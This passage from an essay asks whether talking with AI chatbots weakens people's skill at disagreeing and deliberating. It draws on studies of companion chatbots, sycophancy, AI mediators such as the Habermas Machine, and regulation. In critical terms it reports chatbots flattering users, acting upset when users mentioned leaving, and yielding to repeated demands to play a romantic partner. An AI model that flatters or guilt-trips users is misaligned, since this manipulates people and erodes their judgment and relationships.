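One participant reported both kinds of change. Her AI companion had taught her to pause before lashing out, and she had become more patient with other people's anger. But after months of having her own feelings validated, she found it difficult to comfort someone else. This fits the earlier distinction between social skills. A chatbot can coach users to control their tempers, but it never needs comforting, so talking to it gives them no practice at comforting others.

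Accounts from younger users are similar. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to be by teenagers. One user valued a chatbot for never asking for anything in return. Another wrote that their chatbot gave them most of what they wanted and that it was now harder for real people to meet their expectations. A third said that practising romantic conversations with a chatbot had given them the confidence to tell their crush they liked him.

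AI companions sometimes make demands, but mostly for the user's attention. Some users said their chatbots acted upset when they mentioned going away, and one felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Meeting such demands is poor practice for a disagreement with a brother who needs money and may be right.

These studies show how the mechanism might work but don't measure how often it does. Chen and Hiniker recruited most of their participants through online communities and from people who had already spoken publicly about AI relationships, and the posts come from users who wanted to discuss theirs. Nobody in either study reported on political disagreement. No experiment has tested whether agreeable AI makes people avoid political conversations, though it is reasonable to guess that people who find their friends too much effort will find political opponents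 even more so.

### Agreement as a design choice

Companies may be able to make chatbots agree less. Ibrahim and colleagues created their affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots from the same underlying model, mainly by changing its instructions. If companies can do the same, the evidence so far counts against current products more than against AI conversation in general.

Companies have reasons to leave the setting as it is, however. They train models partly on which replies people prefer. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours whatever satisfies users immediately. If a user rates a reply within seconds, the rating can't reflect that she and her brother stopped speaking a month later.

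Cheng's participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

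Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng's results, because Cheng compared agreement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with a more agreeable one. Together, the studies suggest that companies have little reason to make their products more flattering but would risk losing users by making them much less so.

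Users can also undo a company's restrictions. One of the young women in Chen and Hiniker's study told a chatbot that she loved it, and it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She kept asking for three or four days until it agreed to be her partner.

### What the law requires

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to point those who express suicidal thoughts towards help. Most also protect minors, for example with measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation.

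These laws address serious dangers, but they barely address AI's tendency to agree with users. Cheng's second experiment suggests that telling people a reply comes from an AI does not make its agreement less persuasive. Stronger warnings may not help either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a study by Ibrahim and colleagues whose title states that warning labels "shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence".

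China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that offer human-like emotional interaction (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Just Security describes the rules as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment directly, and contrasts them with the American focus on children and suicide. Limits on attachment might reduce the number of people who come to prefer a chatbot's company, but a chatbot can still agree with someone who isn't attached to it.

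A second New York law comes closest to addressing the problem. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans companion chatbots from using 12 features with anyone under 18, including "flattery or sycophancy", according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). The state's attorney general can sue companies that break it. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Levy quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who says the law's loose wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot flatters a 15-year-old by telling her she was right to be angry with her mother.

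The ban does not protect adults, but it may affect them. Popular AI points out that companies must either remove the listed features for users in New York or confirm that anyone asking for them is an adult. A company that doesn't want to check ages may have to make its chatbot less flattering for everyone in the state.

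## Whether an AI can be a partner in democratic deliberation

Companies could in principle stop chatbots from agreeing too readily. Suppose one company has. The woman who quarrelled with her brother now has an AI that can explain the law on care homes, is always patient, favours neither side and tells her when her argument is bad. It probably argues better than her brother does. Moral and democratic theory offer four reasons to think that something would still be missing. They concern reciprocity, standing, exit and stakes. Most of the theorists were writing about people, so applying their ideas to AI goes beyond what they said.

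### Reciprocity

One simple way to check whether an equal could accept a reason is to imagine being in that person's position. The woman could have been the one with small children and a mortgage, and a reason she would reject in that position is a poor one to give her brother. This check doesn't work between her and a chatbot, because she could never have been a chatbot and it could never have been short of money.

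The philosopher Iris Marion Young distrusted this check even between people. Ford (2004) describes her example of a mother and daughter, who cannot simply trade positions because they belong to different generations and play different parts in the relationship. According to *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* (La Caze, 2020), Young thought that reciprocity expresses moral respect, but that people's histories and social positions differ too much for anyone to understand another's experience by imagining herself in it. If reciprocity required being able to trade positions, many pairs of citizens would fail too, so being unlike us does not by itself disqualify an AI as a partner in deliberation.

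Where a reason comes from also matters less than whether the other person could accept it. If a chatbot suggests that selling the house would let their father live near his grandchildren, the woman can weigh that reason and discuss it with her brother. Reciprocity allows AI to be a source of reasons, but it still requires her to give her reasons to her brother, even if she has already given them to the chatbot.

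### Standing

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains what it is to owe someone a reason with the example of a man standing on your foot. You could get him to move by letting him see that you are in pain. A grimace would be enough, and anyone able to relieve the pain would have the same reason to act. Or you could demand that he move because it is your foot. He can accept this reason only if he accepts your authority to make the demand, and with it your right to complain if he stays put. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal. By contrast, someone might carefully avoid stepping on other people's feet but deny that he is accountable to anyone for doing so. He does no damage, but in Darwall's view he does not respect them as persons.

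A citizen who would pay more under a new care law can demand a justification from its supporters. An AI can point out that the law is unfair, but the law doesn't wrong the AI, which pays no taxes and has no parent to look after. A supporter who answered all of a chatbot's objections but none of her neighbours' would still owe a justification to the neighbours who would pay more.

The best reply is that one party can voice another's demand, as lawyers do for clients and charities do for small children. The AI could usefully make the woman face her brother's demand by pressing her on why he should give up his share of the money from the house. But as Darwall notes, a person with a claim can also release someone from it or forgive them. Even if the woman convinces the AI that her plan is fair, her brother has not agreed to it.

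Darwall's broader theory is open to dispute. Metapsychology's *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a review of his book, questions whether he has shown that people commit themselves to mutual accountability just by making demands of each other. The argument about AI doesn't depend on that claim, only on the ordinary idea that people who must obey a law are entitled to ask why.

Humphries (2021) raises a different difficulty, arguing that this kind of respect consists mainly in having certain social relations with others, and less in how they see a person. If so, an AI's courtesy is no substitute for respect. But a citizen with secure rights and a vote might then have much of the respect she needs even if nobody ever discussed the care law with her, so conversation would seem less important too.

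### Exit

A user can close the window when a chatbot annoys her, but if she hangs up on her brother, someone still has to stay with their father on Thursday night. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young argues that citizens don't need a shared identity or a common good to cooperate, but they do need to acknowledge that they live in a "space of mutual effect", where people's actions affect one another even unintentionally, and to commit to settling their conflicts peacefully under agreed rules.

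People leave human conversations too. They change the subject, block each other or move to another town. An easy exit can even help people think freely, as Mansbridge argued of private talk. But leaving a conversation is different from leaving a relationship. The woman can close the chatbot's window and start afresh tomorrow, but if she hangs up on her brother, their next call begins with an apology or another quarrel. Many fellow citizens fall somewhere in between. A stranger across the country is nearly as easy to leave as a chatbot, but his vote still affects her taxes.

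### Stakes

Deliberation aims at a decision that will bind people for some time. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson say this distinguishes it from a talk show or an academic seminar. The family keeps the house if the woman persuades her brother, but persuading the AI doesn't get her a vote, a signature on a petition or someone to take the alternate nights.

But one human vote hardly ever decides an election either. In an electorate of 30 million, a woman who wins over a friend has changed only one vote, so by this standard most political talk between friends is nearly as idle as talk with a machine. This objection largely succeeds for national elections, but it fails for small groups. One more ally can settle a family dispute, and on a shift of 20 workers, a second complaint can make a problem look like more than one person's grudge. Friends may also repeat a good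 argument to other people.

### Delegates for people who are absent

Supporters of AI participants worry most about people who never get to deliberate. Citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive, and few people can attend. Couriers who work evenings and daughters who care for a parent at home are likely to miss them.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. On its public platform, an agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. The agent can then join discussions on its own, submit an opinion, propose a joint statement and rank everyone's proposals. A voting rule uses the rankings to pick the winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

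This arrangement weakens the argument from stakes, because a proposal that appeals to other people's agents can change the result. The agents also have a kind of standing borrowed from the people they represent, as a lawyer does. Deliberative theory allows for this, since Gutmann and Thompson (2002), in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, expect reasons from citizens "or their accountable representatives".

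Accountability for what AI agents write looks doubtful, because users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join. A citizen who wants to challenge something an agent wrote would have to take it up with a user who may never have read it.

The agents may also represent the underlying model more than the user. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same words. The interview figure is based on only 33 opinions, and people who agree will naturally produce similar texts. Still, if the records of users' views had much influence, agents with longer records would be expected to write more distinctive opinions, and they did not.

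### Simulated citizens

A bolder proposal would involve no users. Organisers would describe citizens to a language model, have it argue as each of them and study the result. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) makes part of the case for AI participants by citing research suggesting that diverse groups can out-think small groups of experts, but that this advantage shrinks as problems become larger and more complex. It also cites a weakness of the simulations, in which agents with assigned political positions drift towards the model's own leanings as a debate goes on.

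In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys and compared the answers, group by group, with those of real respondents. The average gap was 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons of two groups' support for a policy, the simulated groups had the same order as the real ones in 49 and the opposite order in 51. The simulated people were also too alike. Two of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

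When the agents debated in groups of six, between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, and their exchanges looked respectful and responsive. But in five of the six models tested, the groups ended with nearly the same positions when no agent could see what the others had written, so most of the apparent persuasion did not depend on the exchange.

The researchers then recreated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the three-day discussion and 59.2% after it. When the agents were based on real respondents, the simulations with all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real event, and each agent had only five facts about its respondent, so better simulations may be possible. Jang and colleagues see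 more promise in using such debates to bring out arguments for people to consider, though they could not measure how well that works.

That more modest use could help a council whose consultation has attracted no couriers. Simulating a courier might bring up the unpaid waiting between orders, which nobody in the room had considered. But Young values people's accounts of their own circumstances partly because they contain things outsiders don't know. She cites disabled people, who can show everyone else how buildings and jobs are designed for a certain kind of body. A simulation can cover steps and narrow doors, but not the fact that the town hall lift has been out of order since March.

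An AI that stands in for absent citizens can also hide their absence. In the early 1990s, Oregon ranked the medical treatments it would fund for poor residents, mainly by cost and benefit, and put capping a tooth above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the state held community meetings and revised the list. Gutmann and Thompson report that the process also showed that the poor citizens whom the decision would affect most were absent. If an AI had simulated those citizens, the meetings might have seemed to include everyone.

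*The Synthetic Public* (Feofanov, 2026) treats deliberation and simulation as opposing political tendencies. That is fair when a simulation replaces a meeting, but too sweeping when organisers use it to prepare for one. Using AI to include more people could also keep some away. Jungherr (2025) warns that deliberation loses legitimacy if groups opt out because they are uncomfortable with AI.

### Books, foreign friends and mediators

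People already learn from partners who lack some or all of what the ideal AI lacks. Comparing these partners shows how much the arguments from standing, exit and stakes can prove.

| Partner in a discussion of the care law | Can demand that the law be justified to them | Hard to walk away from | Can offer a vote or practical help | What the discussion can teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother | Yes | Yes | Yes | His reasons, and how to live with the disagreement |
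| A book | No | No | No | The other side's reasons |
| An imagined opponent | No | No | No | Weak points one can find alone |
| A foreign friend | No | Partly | Help but no vote | New reasons, answering back, staying friends |
| A human mediator | Only as a citizen | No | Not in that role | Listening and restating fairly |
| The ideal AI | No | No | No | New reasons, answering back |

A foreign friend is the hardest case for critics of AI. She has no vote and won't live under the law, yet an evening's argument with her could clearly make the woman better at defending her view and more willing to change it, so learning doesn't require a partner with standing or stakes. The friend is also a difficult case for AI's supporters, because even if the woman convinces her, the neighbours who must pay for the law still haven't had an answer. A person can also have standing without a vote. A 15-year-old,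 for example, can't vote but lives under the law and can ask why it is fair.

In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, imagines people in isolated pods who develop a policy by talking only to a machine. He argues that this isn't deliberation, because people build trust and come to understand each other's values through friction with one another. But a human mediator who drafts a compromise may also have no stake in the outcome, and mediators sometimes keep hostile parties in separate rooms and carry messages between them. These parties still respond to each other and have to live with the agreement they sign. Sætra therefore has a stronger case that people separated in this way miss a chance to build trust than that they aren't deliberating.

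### If AI systems had interests

Some of these arguments depend on AI systems having no interests of their own. If AI systems did have interests, a law could harm them, and people might owe them some consideration. A user who closed the chat window for convenience might then be wronging the AI.

However, having interests would not be enough to give an AI the kind of standing Darwall describes. A dog whose paw is under your shoe gives you a reason to move, but it can't demand a justification from you or answer for its own conduct. Khurana stresses that recognition between persons has to be mutual. An AI would need to be able to make claims and to answer for how it treated others. If it could, the arguments from reciprocity and standing would be much weaker. The argument from stakes would change only if the AI could also vote or act as an ally.

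Such an AI would be a less convenient adviser. The woman would have to ask what it wanted, as she does with her brother.

### Legitimacy and skill

The four arguments support the claim that talking to AI can't make a law legitimate far better than the claim that it can't make anyone better at deliberating. Gutmann and Thompson hold that officials should consult the people who must live with a decision, even when the officials are sure they know what is right. A flawless AI could have told Oregon to rank appendectomies above tooth capping, but Oregonians would still have had no say in the list. Someone who values deliberation only as a way to reach good policies can reject this argument.

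Premise 5, that talking to AI does not give equivalent practice, doesn't follow from a philosophical account of what an AI lacks. Law students practise in moot courts, where they argue invented cases before a pretend judge, and this practice is useful even though the verdict binds nobody. Premise 5 therefore needs evidence about what people learn from talking to AI.

Being able to leave a conversation and having something at stake in it may still affect how much people learn, by changing how motivated they are. Young argues that having to answer to people in other positions pushes speakers from "I want this" towards reasons of justice, since others are unlikely to accept wanting something as a reason. People may make less effort for a listener who has nothing to lose. Researchers could test this by asking people to defend a proposal either to an AI or to someone who would have to live under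 it, then having independent judges score their reasons.

Disagreeing well includes staying in the relationship afterwards, and a chatbot offers only limited practice at this because it has no lasting tie to the user. A woman can use a patient chatbot to rehearse telling her brother that she won't sell the house, but she can't rehearse having him over for lunch the following Sunday when neither of them has changed their mind.

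## AI as practice opponent, coach and mediator

Rehearsing a quarrel is useful only if the opponent resists. An ordinary chatbot playing the woman's brother may give in as soon as she mentions their father's happiness, so she learns nothing about what to do when her real brother doesn't. Researchers have built systems that do resist, and others that suggest better wording during an argument or draft statements that a divided group could accept. Studies of these systems provide the best evidence against premise 5, that talking to AI does not give people practice equivalent to talking with each other. But most of the studies measured people while the AI was still helping them, and premise 5 is about how well people manage with each other without it.

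### A simulated opponent

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets people practise an argument and shows them what they might have said instead. It relies on a theory from conflict research that sorts remarks into appeals to interests, which discuss what each side needs, appeals to rights, which cite a rule or a standard of fairness, and appeals to power, which make a threat. In the quarrel over the house, the woman could appeal to interests by asking what worries her brother about the alternate nights. She could appeal to rights by reminding him that he promised their father he could stay, or to power by warning him that she will tell the whole family he only wants the money. According to the theory, appeals to rights or power tend to provoke more of the same, so people should mostly discuss interests.

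Before each reply, the language model behind Rehearsal chooses the kind of move the opponent would make next and scores how close the dispute is to a resolution, then writes a reply to match. The opponent agrees only after the user has appealed to interests several times. The system also suggests other messages the user could have sent and can show how the opponent would have answered them.

Without these extra steps, a language model given a simple instruction to act out a conflict conceded too fast and began offering solutions even when the user had offered none. With the scoring step alone, it hardly ever changed its position, whatever the user said. Two evaluators ranked the replies without knowing which version had written them. The simply instructed model did about as well as the full system in the first three turns, but far worse in the last three messages. A user might therefore not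 notice the problem in a short rehearsal with an ordinary chatbot.

To test the system, the researchers showed 40 people a four-minute video about the theory and gave them a written summary. Half of them also practised with Rehearsal. Everyone then had a text chat with a researcher who acted out a dispute none of them had seen before. The participants knew they were talking to a real person, and the researcher did not know who had practised. Each side sent ten messages.

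| What participants appealed to or did | Average uses after Rehearsal | Average uses after the video and summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Made a proposal | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Power | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Rights | About 0 | 0.5 |

Those who had practised did not score significantly better on a quiz about the theory, so they seem to have gained skill more than knowledge. They also used that skill with a person, without the AI's help, which is evidence that practice with a machine can carry over to people.

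The trial is much weaker evidence that this practice is as good as practice with people. Its comparison group watched a video instead of practising, so an hour with an argumentative friend might have worked as well or better. The test also came straight after the training and rewarded what the training had taught, because the researcher followed the same theory, retaliating against threats and yielding when participants kept cooperating. The woman's brother might refuse to yield however often she asks about his worries, and she would have to see him again the following Thursday.

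A better trial would recruit people who expect a difficult conversation with someone they know. Researchers could randomly assign them to rehearse with an AI, with a friend or not at all. A month later, they would ask the other party whether the conversation took place, how it went and whether the two are still speaking.

Rehearsal also suits family quarrels better than politics. Its users almost stopped appealing to rules and fairness, which the theory counts as progress. But a citizen who would be burdened by a new care law is entitled to call it unfair, and Young thinks that arguing with people in other positions should push speakers to appeal to justice. A carer who learns to talk only about needs may get on better with her brother but give up her best argument against the law.

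### Better wording during an argument

For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun laws online, each with someone who disagreed. By design, a language model helped one of the two people in half of the conversations. Before some of that person's messages were sent, the model offered three alternative versions. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could reasonably hold a different view, and one was simply more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

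Users accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The new versions changed the tone but not the subjects. When the assistant had made at least one suggestion, the user's partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on a scale that covered respect and feeling understood. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect opponents' views and let them be heard. This increase was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants had conversations that long.

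People who received the suggestions did not rate their conversations higher, perhaps because their partners had no help sounding more understanding. But their respect for opponents rose about as much as their partners' did. The assistant had no detectable effect on anyone's views about gun laws, so its help with disagreement didn't depend on persuading anyone.

The experiment supports this kind of coaching as an aid to conversation, since both people had to read an opponent's view and reply. It doesn't show that either of them learned to converse this way without help. Restating someone's point normally requires listening to it and working out what it means, but here the software could do that and the user only had to click, so the partner might feel understood even if the user had understood very little. Nobody tested how the users wrote to opponents without the assistant, and when Argyle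 and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effects.

The same limit applies to help with empathy. Argyle and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI helped people write more empathetic messages while giving each other mental health support online. A kinder reply benefits the person in distress even if the AI suggested the words. But to learn whether the helper has become more empathetic, researchers would have to remove the AI and compare the helper's messages with earlier ones. Without that test, they can't tell whether the assistant is what Chwalisz and colleagues call a complementary tool, one that leaves the skill intact.

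### Preparing for a hard conversation

People also use chatbots to prepare for conversations with other people. Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* One man told the chatbot how the person he wanted to talk to usually reacted, then asked for wording that would not provoke them and a way to leave the conversation if it went badly. He used only the phrases he liked and put them into his own words. One woman used facts from AI to explain to her family that what she was going through was real.

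Another woman had learned from an AI how to express disagreement with her family. She didn't copy its messages but said she was "learning the structure by heart". A change like this would make a chatbot a complementary tool, but the evidence is one person's self-report, and the researchers did not observe her conversations.

Preparing for an argument with a chatbot risks hardening a person's position. One man described asking a chatbot to judge an argument, learning that he was in the wrong and apologising. On other occasions the chatbot agreed with him, and he went into the confrontation more certain that he was right. He told the other person that they could ask the chatbot. When someone cites a chatbot this way, the other person has to argue against a judgment based on one side's account, which they never heard.

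Other participants shared this worry. One wanted AI not to make the other person "feel like a villain", and another wanted it to offer several interpretations and leave the decision to her. These wishes describe what users think a responsible chatbot should do, not what chatbots usually do. The study's written scenarios also steered people towards such answers. In the conflict scenario, participants read that they were turning to AI "not to take your side" but to steady themselves and decide how to respond, an instruction the woman did not have on her angry evening.

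### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

In rehearsal and coaching, one person gets help. A mediator works for everyone in a dispute. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built one from two language models and named it after Jürgen Habermas. Small groups, usually of five people in Britain, used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

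1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, typically with reasons. The average was 65 words.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. The other model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings.
4. The group members rank several of the leading drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to them.
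5. Each person privately writes a criticism of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the group ranks these too.
7. Everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election favours compromises. Suppose five neighbours are discussing who should pay for elderly care, and the system has drafted three statements. Statement A says families should pay more. Statement B says families who can afford it should pay more, and the state should pay for a carer on some nights. Statement C says the state should pay for everything.

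| Predicted ranking, best first | Number of neighbours |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 |

Only one neighbour puts B first, so B would lose an ordinary vote. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. The system's voting rule compares the drafts in pairs, so it selects B. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this voting step did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

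#### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and promised a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs and only weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

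People preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. Those with the minority view made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had 29% of the weight in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the machine's statements don't seem to have won approval merely by favoring the majority.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person who moves from the smaller side to the larger raises the score by 40 points. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one such move in every five groups:

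8 ÷ 40 = 0.2 moves per group, or 1 person in 25

This is the net change, and more people than that probably shifted somewhat. In about 30% of the discussions, participants said they had moved closer to the group's view, while 60% reported no change.

Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class, and held three weekly sessions with them in 2023 on nine subjects. Opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups on five of the subjects. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not move.

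#### A discussion in which nobody speaks to anyone else

Participants in these experiments wrote to the machine, which wrote back to the group, and they never talked to each other. The researchers acknowledge that people may lose the chance to form relationships as a result. In his essay for CACM, Sætra adds that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust each other, respect their opponents or understand them better. Without such measures, it is possible that participants accepted the same wording but remained strangers.

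One result seems to answer him, but it doesn't compare the AI mediator with a conversation. In a separate experiment, 372 people only read and rated each other's written opinions, without an AI mediator, and their groups became no less divided. The paper's summary describes this as a direct exchange of views, but participants could not ask a question, answer an objection or learn that someone had an elderly father at home. The experiment suggests that mediation reduces division more than reading opponents' opinions does.

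In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The benefit may therefore come from a good summary of the disagreement, whoever writes it, and AI's main advantage may be that it can write one within seconds. Speed matters in public decisions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe an American consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys that took 20 years, though doctors and patient groups praised the result.

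Another objection, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe, is that the Habermas Machine's design conflicts with Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not as the result organisers should aim at. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a group statement can describe a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it for that reason. Their argument is reasonable, but a higher agreement score still meets none of the four criteria of healthy deliberation set out at the start. To show that the machine helps with the first criterion, researchers would have to ask participants to state their opponents' reasons and let the opponents judge the answers.

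Low and colleagues, who designed AI agents to deliberate for absent users, object that systems like the Habermas Machine save the mediator effort but still require participants to read, write and come back. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to collect opinions from as many people as possible, but if the aim is practice, the reading and writing are the useful part. Criticising a draft at least makes a participant consider a statement that includes her opponents' views, and she gets no practice if an agent does this for her.

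AI can also join a discussion in which people still talk directly to each other. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe an experiment in which Afghan men and women discussed contentious political issues in mixed groups. When a language model took part, the women contributed a wider range of ideas.

### Talking politics with the AI itself

A chatbot can also be the only partner in a political discussion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared such discussions with deliberative polls such as America in One Room to find out whether the discussions change opinions in a good way. Their summary, published by the Cosmos Institute as *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, proposes that an AI's influence on people's views should resemble that of such a poll. The advantage of this standard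 is that people can accept it without agreeing on which opinions are correct.

The researchers used four American polls with 2,460 participants in all. They then recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six leading models of 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three-quarters discussed proposals from the polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. The rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

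About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so it seems to have come from the content of the conversations. The six models had similar effects.

In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After conversations with AI, it widened by 0.03 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Opinions overall also became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than among people who had discussed travel.

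Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. The polls also differed from the chats in almost every other way. Poll participants spent many hours on the issues, had balanced briefing materials and heard from experts who disagreed. A Republican who talked to an AI for a weekend with the same materials might also have moved closer to the Democrats.

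In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot also favoured users' leanings but still brought people on opposite sides closer together. This makes it harder to blame agreement alone when a chatbot fails to narrow the gap between parties, but many of the experiment's questions concerned money or other personal decisions, where party loyalty matters less. Perhaps AI narrows differences that come from missing information, while closing the gap between parties requires more, such as meeting a sensible person from the other side.

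A matching shift in opinion also doesn't prove that people reasoned well. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that a model could move users in the right direction with bad arguments. The study measured opinions rather than skills, and someone can learn from a chatbot why a carbon tax might work and still be unable to discuss it with a neighbour who drives a lorry.

Even so, these conversations have some value as practice. Participants sent more than six messages on average, although the study required only two, and most enjoyed the conversation. A person who has nobody to argue with can at least learn which of her reasons are weak. She might also accept facts she would doubt from an opponent, as participants did in the experiment by Braghieri and colleagues.

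### Who would take part

An AI mediator or moderator helps only people who agree to use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described public discussions to 1,850 Germans and varied whether a person or an AI performed tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts or calming disruptive speakers. People were less willing to join when an AI performed these tasks, and they expected the discussion to be worse.

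The differences were small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join either kind of discussion, but sceptics were less willing to join one that used AI. An assembly that relies on AI could therefore over-represent people who like the technology, even if it looked balanced by age, income and education. That would be a particular problem for an assembly on how to regulate AI.

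Respondents objected most to using AI to sort, summarise and combine arguments, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does. They objected less to using it as a fact-checker. The discussions were hypothetical, so their answers may not accurately predict how they would feel after trying such a system. The people who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements had used it, but they had also agreed to take part in an experiment. Organisers of a real assembly have to persuade people who have never tried such a system.

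### Whether these uses bring people back together

Rehearsal and preparation are meant to lead to a conversation with another person. The woman who practises being calm with a simulated brother has gained little until she rings the real one. Rewording works only while two people are talking. These uses therefore work against the loss that premise 5 predicts, but only if the conversation happens, and none of the studies shows that it does. A nervous person might rehearse the same call every evening and never make it. One young adult in Liu and Ishfaq's study suggested that the AI should address this kind of dependence by not replying when the same question keeps coming up.

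The same mediation software can bring people together or let them avoid meeting, depending on how the organisers use the result. If the neighbours open a meeting with statement B, they start with a fair account of what divides them and can spend the evening discussing it. They never have to meet if the council simply adopts the statement. People who discuss politics with a chatbot, or let an agent do it for them, may become better informed, but nothing in the process leads to a meeting with their opponents, so they can avoid them indefinitely.

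Most people don't use the designs that did well in these experiments. Rehearsal and the Habermas Machine began as research projects, while most personal conversation with AI takes place on general-purpose assistants and companion chatbots. Users can tell an assistant to play their brother and refuse to give in, and current models probably follow such an instruction better than the model Shaikh and colleagues tested in 2023. But users have to think of asking for this when they may prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI's published categories don't separate rehearsing a conversation from complaining about one, so they can't be used to count how many people rehearse.

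The evidence on people's preferences is not encouraging. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, more than half picked the affirming one. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, accept that users may prefer validation to challenge, but they want developers to judge systems for public discussion by how well people deliberate rather than how satisfied they are. A council that commissions its own platform can realistically adopt that standard, but a company that sells companionship has little reason to do so.

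Better designs would also make little difference to the average user. By the earlier estimate, she has a personal conversation with ChatGPT about once every 20 weeks, so even if every one became a rehearsal, she would get only two or three a year. Only heavy users have enough personal conversations for the design to matter, and no trial has tested whether they would keep using a chatbot that argued back and then told them to talk to a family member.

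## How individual losses could add up across a society

Premise 6 is that individual losses add up across a society and do not correct themselves. The harm to a society depends on how many conversations are lost and which ones, because only some conversations bring together people who disagree.

### Confidants and colleagues

People mostly confide in friends and relatives who share their politics. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Mutz reported in *Hearing the Other Side* that only 34% of Americans talked regularly to someone they thought disagreed with them politically, and 23% could recall a political conversation with such a person.

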